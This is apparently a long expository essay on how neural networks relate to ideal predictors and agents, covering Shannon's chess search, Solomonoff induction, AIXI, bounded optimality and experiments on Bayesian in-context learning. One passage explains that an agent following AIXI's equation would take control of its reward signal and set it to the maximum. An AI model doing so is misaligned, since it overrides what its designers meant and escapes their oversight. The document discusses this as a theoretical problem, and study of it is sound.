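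The result for language and vision depends on how one measures similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even when the representations have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how high the score was by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of points, but it survived for measures of which items are close neighbours. Two networks may therefore both place a lion near a tiger but differ in how far they place both from a teapot.

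Even this weaker agreement has some bearing on successors to today's networks. If the data largely determine which things a network treats as similar, a new architecture trained on the same data will still reflect the data's complexity, and some of what researchers learn about transformers should apply to it. But the language models Huh and colleagues tested were all transformers, so their test is poor evidence about very different designs.

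Even when two networks learn the same similarities between points, one can be much easier for people to read. Rotating all the points together keeps every distance the same but changes the individual numbers. One unit might respond only to tigers before the rotation, and to a blend of tigers, teapots and legal contracts afterwards. The statisticians Veronika Ročková of Chicago Booth and Edward George use this freedom to look for the rotation that leaves as many connections as possible at zero. Ročková told Chicago Booth that infinitely many other rotations fit the data equally well. Sparse training similarly pushes a network towards a readable arrangement.

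### The candidates compared

All of the candidates still require people to state what a system should do, so the table covers the other obstacles. The last column gives the range of tasks on which each candidate has worked so far.

| Candidate | Predicting training | Reading the mechanism | Proving properties | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space and lookup-table layers | Exact only for simple layers | Slightly harder, since the state merges earlier tokens | No easier | Broad, when mixed with attention |
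| Diffusion language models | Slightly harder, since the exact loss is hard to compute | No easier | No easier | Broad |
| Predictive world models | Harder, since the target can move | Readable rule for choosing, unreadable descriptions | No easier | Images, video and short robot tasks |
| Weight-sparse transformers | No clear gain | Much easier for simple tasks | Worst case unchanged | Small models of code and stories |
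| Concept bottlenecks | No clear gain | Easier after the concepts, no easier before | Easier after the concepts if that stage is simple | Narrow tasks with known concepts |
| Neural additive models | No clear gain | Easy, one curve at a time | Much easier | Tables of data with little interaction |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | No clear gain | Easier if a short formula exists | Worst case unchanged | Mainly scientific formulas |
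| Programs written by networks | Unchanged for the network | Easy if the program is short | Easier in a restricted language | Tasks with an automatic test |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Not required | Required for the world model, not the network | Possible for limited properties | Simple controlled systems |

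## Why theorists study ideal solutions that cannot be run

A theorem about transformers may not apply to whatever replaces them. Some theorists avoid this problem by studying the task instead of the system that performs it. They ask what a perfect solution would be, even if no computer could run it, and how closely a real system could approximate it. Such a solution is called unbounded because it assumes unlimited computing power, while a bounded solution has to work on a computer that could exist.

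### Two kinds of ideal

Physicists often approximate a real gas with an ideal gas, a simplified model whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Perfect play in chess is a different kind of ideal, one that real players aim for and approximate.

An ideal solution is a standard for judging real systems, so it isn't wrong when a real system falls short of it. If a grandmaster misses a forced win, the definition of perfect play stays the same. The ideal gas law, by contrast, describes how gases behave, so physicists correct it when a gas under very high pressure takes up more space than the law predicts.

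An ideal solution can also be a terrible model of real behaviour. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the mathematician who founded information theory, imagined a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect. They look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one of them resigns or they agree to a draw, which is nothing like what happens in real tournaments.

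An infinitely wide neural network can be a simplified model of real networks or a target that they approximate. The neural tangent kernel is a simplified model because it leaves out the feature learning that makes real image networks more accurate, which theorists treat as a failure of the description. In the rich regime, however, networks keep learning features at any width. If finite size has no benefit of its own, as the Discretization Hypothesis implies, the infinite network is also a target, and widening a finite network brings it closer.

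Bayesian inference is also used both as a standard for correct reasoning and as a model of how real learners behave. It updates probabilities by multiplying each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the new evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Legg gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be double-headed, double-tailed or fair. After four heads in a row, the probability that it is double-headed is 16/17. Someone who still thinks the coin is probably fair has made a mistake by the Bayesian standard, but their answer is also evidence against Bayesian inference as a psychological theory of how people reason. Singular learning theory uses an idealised Bayesian learner as a simplified model of gradient descent.

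### Chess before and after Shannon

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel toured the United States with the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine built by Wolfgang von Kempelen. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He argued that a mechanism such as Charles Babbage's calculating machine can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he said, no particular move has to follow any other, and even if the machine's own moves were fixed, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them.

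Poe had noticed that chess is difficult because a game can continue in so many ways. He didn't see that a machine could go through the possibilities one at a time and work out an answer to each.

In the full text in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost. A true machine would always win, he thought, because the principle that let it win one game would let it win them all. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that wins occasionally is easier to build than one that always wins. Poe was nearly right, because a single principle does cover both weak and perfect play, but perfect play needs vastly more computation.

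Shannon's principle is to work backwards from the end of a chess game. Each finished game has a value of +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. A position's value is the highest among the positions White can move to if it is White's turn, and the lowest among those Black can move to if it is Black's turn. Repeating this calculation back to the current position gives its exact value and the best move. The calculation always finishes, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon puts the longest possible game at 6,350 moves.

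Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves at a time, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game about 10^120. He wrote that a machine checking one game per microsecond would take over 10^90 years to choose the first move, though his figures give about 10^106. Hsu (2025) estimates in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that modern hardware is about 10^8 times faster than Shannon assumed, which makes almost no difference. Storing the right move for every position would require about 10^43 entries.

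For some games the ideal solution is practical. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. You can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column contains only one 1, so the player to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 makes every count even.

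Nobody knows a short rule like this for chess, so Shannon proposed estimating the value of a position. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves. The program looks a few moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards as before. If White has three moves and Black's best replies lead to values of +1, −7 and −6, White should choose the first.

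A chess program that looks three moves ahead for each side must evaluate about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at one microsecond each. Shannon expected such a program to play poorly, partly because counting pieces halfway through an exchange of queens is misleading. He therefore suggested following checks and captures further than other moves, and evaluating only quiet positions.

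Later programmers found a way, called alpha-beta pruning, to skip much of the search without changing its result. Suppose White already has a move worth +1. If Black has a reply to a different move that leads to a position worth −7, the program needn't examine Black's other replies to that move, because White won't choose it.

IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine had 480 special chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could cover every line of play to a depth of about 12 half-moves (six by each side), and it followed forcing lines further. At that speed, examining all 30^12 possible lines of that length one by one would have taken more than 130 years. Deep Blue's estimates used over 8,000 features of a position, and the team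 spent most of the year before the match on them.

Shannon's ideal solution supplied none of these improvements, which took 47 years, but it specified the search that they made faster. A program that looks further ahead comes closer to that ideal.

### Predicting without knowing the rules

A chess program is given the rules from the start. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff looked for an ideal way to predict data when the rules behind them are unknown. His method, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that could have produced the data.

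Each program p of length ℓ(p) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for every bit. Let x be the data so far, a string of 0s and 1s, and let

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps their total weight at or below 1.

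As a toy case, suppose there are only three programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 8/32 | 000000000000… |
| B | 4 bits | 2/32 | 001001001001… |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 000100010001… |

If the data start with 00, all three programs fit. Only B predicts that the next symbol is 1, so the probability of a 1 is 2/11, or about 18%. If the next symbol is 0, that rules out B and leaves A with 8/9 of the weight and C with 1/9, so the probability that the fourth symbol is 1 is about 11%. If the fourth symbol is 1, only C remains, and it predicts every later symbol correctly. The method gave the most weight to the shortest program until the data contradicted it. In the full version, infinitely many other programs would still fit, so the probability given to the correct next symbol would get close to 100% without reaching it.

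Suppose a program of L bits produces the data, and the predictor always chooses the symbol with more weight behind it. The predictor then makes at most L mistakes, however long the sequence is. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each mistake removes at least half of what remains, because at least that much was behind the wrong symbol. The correct program always keeps its weight of 2^(−L), so the total can halve at most L times.

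If the source is partly random, like a biased coin, even the best predictor can only give probabilities. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a version of the limit for this case. Legg states it as

total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K.

The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, and the total is an average over the sequences the source might produce. For a source with a Kolmogorov complexity (K) of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347 over an infinite sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

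These guarantees hold for any source that a program can describe, but their strength depends on the programming language. If a badly chosen language makes the right program a million bits longer, the limit allows up to a million more mistakes.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. A program that has matched the data so far may print another symbol or run for ever without printing one, and deciding which is a form of the halting problem. A computer can get closer to M(x) by running more programs for longer, since the sum can only grow, but it can't determine how much is still missing. The opposite sequences described earlier give another proof. Every computable predictor fails on one of them, but Solomonoff induction eventually predicts any sequence that a program can print, so it isn't computable.

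### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction only watches. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an ideal agent that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. For an agent that is about to take its first action, a1, and looks one action further ahead, the rule that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) give in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* becomes

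choose a1 to maximise Σ max Σ (r1 + r2)·W.

The first sum covers everything the agent might observe after a1, including the reward r1. The maximum is over the agent's second action, a2, and the second sum covers everything it might observe after a2, including the reward r2. W is the total weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) of the programs q that would respond to these actions with these observations and rewards. The calculation resembles Shannon's, but it takes a weighted average over possible worlds instead of assuming that Black makes the best reply.

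AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. Suppose two programs fit an agent's experience, with 80% and 20% of the weight. In both, pulling the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever always gives 0 in the first program and 3 in the second. With one pull remaining, the left lever is better, because the right one gives only 0.6 on average. With ten pulls remaining, trying the right lever once is better. This has an 80% chance of wasting a pull, which leaves a total of 9, and a 20% chance of leading to a total of 30. The average is 13.2, compared with 10 for never trying it.

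According to Legg, Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour approaches the best possible in every setting where a general agent can achieve this. The condition matters because some mistakes are permanent. If one of two identical doors locks behind the agent for ever, no agent can be sure of choosing the other. Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this result is weak, because every possible agent meets the same standard. The paper also showed that a badly chosen programming language can stop AIXI from ever exploring. AIXI is therefore a less secure ideal than Solomonoff induction.

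### A version that runs

Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of limited length and running time. But there are over 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, so this variant is also far too slow to run. Legg wrote in 2008 that all the practical methods derived from such theories were "a mere shadow" of the originals.

Veness and colleagues built a much faster agent, MC-AIXI, by replacing both halves of the ideal. For prediction, they used small decision trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might predict 0 if the last bit was 1, and otherwise check the bit before that. Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff induction. More than 10^45 trees look back at most eight bits, but context tree weighting combines all their predictions exactly, and the computation per bit grows only in proportion to the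 number of bits the trees look back. The agent's trees looked back 32 to 96 bits.

MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all. It usually simulated 500 futures during training, looking 2 to 12 steps ahead, and spent more simulations on actions that seemed promising.

The agent learned to play eight small games almost optimally without knowing the rules. In three-card Kuhn poker, it took five million steps to reach an average of about 1/18 of a chip per round, the best possible against a perfect opponent. It needed 500,000 steps to learn noughts and crosses against a random opponent. In another game, the agent had to listen for a tiger while sitting down, then stand up and open the door that hid a pot of gold. It averaged 3.97 points per step with its full planner and −0.97 with a simpler one. The two planners did about equally well in most of the other games, so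 learning to predict mattered more than planning.

The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

MC-AIXI shows that an uncomputable ideal can guide a working design, since both its preference for simple explanations and its planning come from AIXI. However, AIXI explores because it looks far enough ahead to see the benefit, while MC-AIXI looked only a few steps ahead and had to make random moves to learn enough. Veness and colleagues also say it couldn't handle real images or sound. Neural networks later handled both without being derived from AIXI.

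### What an ideal solution is good for

*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about the work they are trying to do. Claude Shannon couldn't build a perfect chess player, but he knew what calculation it would have to do. Edgar Allan Poe didn't know this, and a faster machine wouldn't have helped him. Yudkowsky accepts that going from a solution that assumes unlimited computing power to a practical one may take decades and need major new ideas.

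The history of language models supports only part of this. Developers trained models that hold conversations although nobody had specified an ideal conversationalist, so people can make progress without an ideal solution. However, the models learned by predicting text, a task that does have an ideal solution. The good behaviour that developers want from the models remains undefined.

An ideal solution can also set an approximate limit on performance. Solomonoff induction assigns any string at least 2^(−K) times the probability that a computable predictor assigns it, where K is the length in bits of that predictor's description. A predictor with a million-bit description that happens to suit the data can therefore outperform Solomonoff induction by at most a million bits in total, or a millionth of a bit per symbol over a trillion symbols. Someone trying to improve a predictor then knows that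 no cleverer design could do much better than Solomonoff induction, even if nobody can calculate exactly how well Solomonoff induction would do.

People can sometimes use an ideal solution to identify individual errors. Programmers have worked backwards through chess positions with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results, so anyone can look up whether a champion's endgame move threw away a win. Without perfect play as a standard, people could only say that another player would have moved differently.

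The ideal also doesn't depend on details of how a system is built, such as its weights or layers. AIXI's equation includes the rewards that the agent receives but not what its designers meant by them. An agent that followed the equation would therefore take control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum if it could. Yudkowsky (2015) uses AIXI as an example of this problem. The conclusion applies to a real system only if that system seeks reward in a similar way.

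### A problem without an ideal solution

Unlimited computing power doesn't make every problem easy. Suppose an AI can design its own successor and wants that successor to keep its goals and to want the same of the next one. Theorists call this the tiling agents problem because each agent repeats the pattern of the last, like tiles on a floor.

The problem is better posed if the agent must approve its successor from general facts about the design, without predicting every action. Otherwise, one easy answer is to let the agent simulate its successor exactly and check everything it will do. An agent can do this only if it is larger than the successor, but people usually want a successor to be more capable, so this answer removes the difficulty that made the problem interesting.

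*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies agents that act only when they can prove that an action is safe. If such an agent and its successor use the same system of axioms, T, the agent can approve the successor only by proving in T that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes this impossible in general. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that what it proves is true.

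The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one with even weaker axioms. If the first agent's system is ten levels above the weakest one available, the chain stops after ten successors. A faster computer doesn't help, because the proof the agent needs doesn't exist. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial workarounds but no satisfactory general solution.

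This is the strongest example of the method's value, because theorists found the obstacle before anyone could build such an agent. But the obstacle may come from the demand for proof, and an agent that accepts very high probabilities instead might avoid it. Its designers would then have to explain how the agent should judge its own reliability.

### How an ideal can mislead

A theorist can assume away the hard part of a problem, for example by letting a system simulate its successor exactly. Defenders of the method reply that theorists should treat a solution that comes too easily as a warning, and write down what it left out as a new requirement. This rule is sensible, but it relies on someone noticing the omission. It also doesn't fully answer people who think intelligence consists mainly of coping with limited time and memory, since an unbounded solution leaves that out.

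A theorist can also hide the hard part in an undefined term. Someone might define a perfect chess program as one that always chooses the move with the greatest "goodness", G, without explaining how to calculate G. The same problem can arise when trying to fix AIXI, which treats the agent as separate from its environment and so has no good way to represent an action that would destroy the agent's own computer. Adding a term for "all effects on the agent itself" doesn't solve this unless someone can say how to calculate the term. The standard test is to ask for a program that would work on an unlimited computer. Shannon's search passes, but the program that uses G fails because nobody can write it without a way to calculate G.

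Solomonoff induction doesn't pass the test as clearly as chess does. A commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue points out that Shannon's search is finite, and that a shallow version could run on machines of his time, which is enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation. A finite version could run every program of up to N bits for N steps, but it would be useless for small N and, for large N, too slow even if the whole observable universe were a computer. The commenter sees several major advances between having no idea how to solve a problem and having a practical method. Solomonoff induction is only the first of these, from no idea to a method that needs infinite computation, and the commenter thinks this is a smaller advance than the one from Poe to Shannon.

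The same commenter concedes that the finite version approaches the ideal as N grows, although nobody can tell how close it is at any given N. Solomonoff induction can therefore define good prediction without showing that it is feasible, whereas Shannon's paper defined good play in chess and also showed that it was feasible.

Another commenter doubts that practical solutions usually resemble ideal ones. With unlimited computing power, one can sort a list by trying every order until the items are in sequence. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but ordinary methods sort them with fewer than a hundred comparisons, and these methods aren't faster versions of the wasteful one. Someone replied that the wasteful method still shows what sorting means, which is better than having no program at all.

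That reply is right, but it means that an ideal solution may lack one of the benefits the chess example seemed to offer. Shannon's ideal showed later programmers roughly how to proceed, while the ideal method for sorting only lets them check whether they have succeeded. Nobody can know in advance which kind a new ideal will be.

### Putting the limits into the ideal

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an alternative in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Instead of asking for the best action, they ask which program would do best on a particular machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run gets a better average result in the given environment. In symbols, the ideal is the program l that maximises

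V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, E the environment and V the average value of the results. The time the program spends calculating counts, because the environment doesn't wait.

Suppose a machine has 60 seconds to solve six puzzles. A careful program takes 10 seconds per puzzle and is right 90% of the time, while a quick one takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time. The careful program is better, averaging 5.4 correct answers to the quick one's 4.2. On a machine ten times slower, the quick program is better, because it still averages 4.2 while the careful one needs 100 seconds per puzzle and finishes none. Shannon's perfect chess player would do very badly by this standard because it would run out of time on its first move.

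Finding the best program for a real machine is usually impossible, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. This standard lets designers combine good parts without perfecting every detail.

Their treatment of unknown deadlines is an example. Suppose a designer has good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, but doesn't know what the deadline will be. The machine can run them in that order and use the answer from the last one to finish. If time runs out after T seconds, the last program to finish was designed for a deadline of more than T/4 seconds. A machine four times faster would therefore do about as well as one that knew the deadline in advance.

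Bounded optimality answers the complaint that ideal solutions ignore limits on computation, but it loses some of the advantages of an unbounded ideal. The best program depends on the machine and the environment, so results are less general. The best program for a powerful computer might also be as hard to understand as a trained neural network. A theorist can write AIXI's rule in one line, but the definition of bounded optimality gives no such description of the program it selects.

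Psychologists use a related idea called resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the mental strategy that best balances good decisions against the time and effort of thinking. Under such a strategy, apparent errors can be sensible. Suppose the evidence gives one of two options a 70% chance of being right. Someone who knew this would always choose that option and be right 70% of the time. Someone who can only imagine possible outcomes, each drawn with the correct probabilities, might imagine one and go with it, and would be right 58% of the time. Imagining three and going with the majority raises this to about 61%.

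If imagining each outcome takes a second and acting on the decision takes another, imagining one outcome per decision gives 0.29 correct decisions per second, while imagining three gives 0.15. Imagining one is therefore better when there are many decisions to make. *One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul and colleagues, similarly found that a few samples, or even one, are often the best choice when sampling takes time.

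A researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable penalties for time and computation. To avoid this, researchers have to measure those penalties separately or predict behaviour in new conditions. They still need the unbounded ideal. For example, the comparison between one and three imagined outcomes uses the true probability of 70%, which the person making the decision may have no time to calculate.

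## Whether trained networks behave like the ideal solutions

Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for ordinary text, but for simpler data, such as coin tosses, researchers can calculate it exactly and compare it with a network's output. They can also check whether the network's internal activity represents the quantities the ideal calculation needs.

### The ideal prediction for a coin

Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a huge collection in which every bias, from 0% to 100% heads, is equally common. After h heads in n tosses, Bayesian inference gives the next toss a probability of heads of

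(h + 1)/(n + 2).

After one head, this is 2/3, or 67%, whereas the observed frequency is 100%. After three heads and a tail, it is 4/6, which is also 67%, whereas the observed frequency is 75%.

A network could learn to make these predictions without anyone programming the formula. Suppose it trains on tosses of millions of coins from the collection. Two thirds of the sequences that begin with three heads and a tail continue with heads, so an output of 67% gives the lowest average loss. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states the general result that Bayesian prediction has the lowest possible average loss on any mixture of tasks. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real network can represent that solution or whether training will produce it.

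After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new coin only by using the tosses in its input. This is in-context learning, and language models also do it when a user gives them a few examples of a task. Many researchers explain it as Bayesian inference. If they are right, a network should output 67% after those four tosses, whatever their order. Its activity should also encode the numbers of heads and tosses, or something equivalent, because the formula uses only these numbers.

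### Small networks on tasks with known answers

Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks on several tasks of this kind. In one, a random rule matches each of 20 symbols with a different output, and the network receives some of the matches before predicting the next. After 15 matches, five outputs remain, so the ideal solution gives each a probability of 20%, which is about 2.3 bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules and the network trained on 100,000, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. A transformer with 2.7 million weights made predictions whose uncertainty was within about a thousandth of a bit of the ideal.

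The ideal solution is the same for every architecture, but how closely a trained network approaches it depends on the design. In another task, the network had to recall which of 16 targets went with a given cue. The transformer was always right, the state-space model Mamba was right 97.8% of the time, and an LSTM, an older design with a fixed-size memory, did no better than chance. Mamba did very well at tracking a hidden state that changes over time.

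An ideal predictor must also choose between kinds of explanation. Suppose a rule rearranges the numbers 0 to 15. It is equally likely to be a shift, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after 15, or an arbitrary rearrangement. One example fits both kinds equally well. If a second example shows the same shift, the probability that the rule is a shift rises to 94%, because an arbitrary rearrangement would match it only one time in 15. A third matching example raises the probability to 99.5%.

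In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained a network with 2.8 million weights on this task. With ordinary numbers, its uncertainty was within 0.12 bits of the ideal on average. They then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and gave the order of the symbols at the start. The average error rose to 1.28 bits, and networks with up to 112 times as many weights also failed. A network could read the order perfectly when that was its only task, but not when it also had to do the arithmetic.

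New symbols caused no trouble if they kept the same meaning throughout training, or if the rule needed no arithmetic. For example, networks came within 0.01 bits of the ideal on rules that swap symbols in pairs. Renaming the symbols does not affect Bayesian inference, so the failures show that the network had learned a procedure tied to particular symbols.

### Networks trained on random programs

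In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the training data are already biased towards simplicity. With unlimited data, running time and network capacity, the network with the lowest loss would implement Solomonoff induction exactly.

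The researchers couldn't calculate the ideal predictions for these data, so they used the programs that generated the data to work out a loose upper limit on the ideal's loss. All their networks had a loss below this limit, which is encouraging but doesn't show how far they were from the ideal.

A stricter test used data from random decision trees. The exact Bayesian solution for such data is context tree weighting, the method MC-AIXI uses to make predictions. The largest transformer matched this solution on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. The ideal solution works at any length, so the transformers had learned something that imitates it only under conditions like those in training.

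A network can also be close to the ideal on average but far from it in rare cases. Li and Teng (2026) prove this by construction in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. For example, suppose one data source always begins with a pattern that has a probability of one in a million under the ideal, and we replace the ideal predictor's next 10,000 predictions after that pattern with coin tosses. This adds at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, to the average total loss, so the result of an evaluation based on averages would barely change. But anyone who uses the predictor on that source gets 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

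Li and Teng also prove that the extra error is small on average, when each source is weighted by how common it is in training. Developers can strengthen the guarantee for a rare family of tasks by giving that family a larger share of the training data, provided the network gets as close to the ideal on the new mixture as it did on the original.

### Belief states inside a network

For many data sources, the ideal calculation needs more than a count. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and an observer starts at an unknown place in the pattern. After seeing 01, the observer knows that the next digit is random. After seeing 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the observer knows different things about its place in the pattern, so its predictions for later digits differ.

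A belief state is the observer's list of probabilities for the possible hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and its distances from the sides represent the three probabilities. The points that an ideal observer can reach sometimes form a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated such a fractal for one source and looked for it in a small transformer trained on that source's output. They used linear regression to find the flat projection of the network's 64-dimensional activity that best matched the belief states. The fractal appeared in this projection, even for data they hadn't used in the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the projection collapsed to a point, so the method doesn't produce the fractal automatically.

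Another source produced two random binary digits, followed by a third that was 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Some of its belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between next-digit predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it didn't need to predict the next digit.

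These networks had trained only on the source in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with up to 9 billion weights. They gave the models long sequences, made up of two or three different letters, from 40 artificial sources. They had designed 30 of the sources for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A linear readout recovered the belief states, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source.

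The researchers also changed the part of the model's activity that represented the belief state to match a different one. The model's predictions shifted to those the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than a readout alone, because a readout can find information the model never uses.

The models' outputs were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. In most cases, a separate readout trained on the internal activity made better predictions than the model itself. The researchers had selected sources that language models predict well, so other sources might give weaker results.

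Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden variable with eight states, which slightly altered a language model's word choices as it wrote ordinary text. After a smaller network trained on this text, a linear readout of its activity identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made and 12.5% for guessing.

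The readout matched the ideal observer's full belief state with an R² of only 0.49. A network trained on text in which the variable changed state at random reached 0.41, so most of the match came from recognising the current state rather than from tracking which states follow which. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched an existing language model for belief states that nobody had planted, and found only one candidate that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

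### A preference for simple functions

Solomonoff induction gives simple explanations a higher probability before seeing any data, and networks with random weights are similarly more likely to compute simple functions. Consider a single unit with seven yes-or-no inputs and no bias, which outputs 1 if its weighted total is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative with probability 1 in 128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. There are 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven inputs, so if all were equally likely, the chance of getting this simple function would be about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

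A single unit can't compute most of those functions, which explains part of the bias. But Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Mingard, Louis and others, that found a bias towards simple functions in larger networks before training. Such a bias would help a network trained on limited data approximate Solomonoff induction.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect training to strengthen the preference. It proves that, in the limit of very complex tasks, a network that minimises its loss plus a suitable penalty on weight size compresses the data almost as well as the best possible program. Weight decay applies a penalty of this kind. However, the theorem is about networks that reach this minimum, and gradient descent may never find one.

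A preference for simplicity is still weak evidence of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any good general predictor exploits regularities and therefore compresses data well. Ordinary file compression, which researchers often use to measure simplicity, doesn't consider all programs or weight them by length. So a network that favours compressible patterns may be very far from the ideal on patterns that only a program can describe compactly, such as the digits of π.

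### Where language models break the rules

A Bayesian predictor can't expect its own probabilities to move in a particular direction. After three heads and a tail, the probability of heads is 2/3. If the next toss is heads, it becomes 5/7, and if it is tails, it becomes 4/7. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

If a predictor violates the martingale property, its predictions can change, on average, when it is given more data that it generated itself, although simulated tosses of a coin contain no new information about the coin.

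Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave language models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Most of the models behaved roughly as a Bayesian predictor would over 25 further tosses, but they often drifted over 100. Most also failed to behave this way with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They warned against using these models for tasks such as filling in missing patients in a clinical trial, where the result could depend on which patient the model filled in first.

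Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian but argue that the departures add little to the loss. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60% after one ordering of the four tosses and 73% after another. A Bayesian predictor would give 67% both times, but each of the model's errors adds only about 0.014 bits per toss to the loss.

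After 256 tosses, the predictions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights were 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian prediction, and those of a model with 14 billion were 0.011 bits worse. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every outcome's probability from being near zero. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency, especially after only a few examples.

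This reply is adequate for predicting the next item in real data. It is less reassuring for the clinical trial, where the model uses its own outputs as evidence and small errors can build up.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined that situation with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers included in the input. Its average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with a few independently generated answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to be consistent, with no loss of accuracy. But the martingale property requires more than steady averages, and a consistent model can still give wrong answers.

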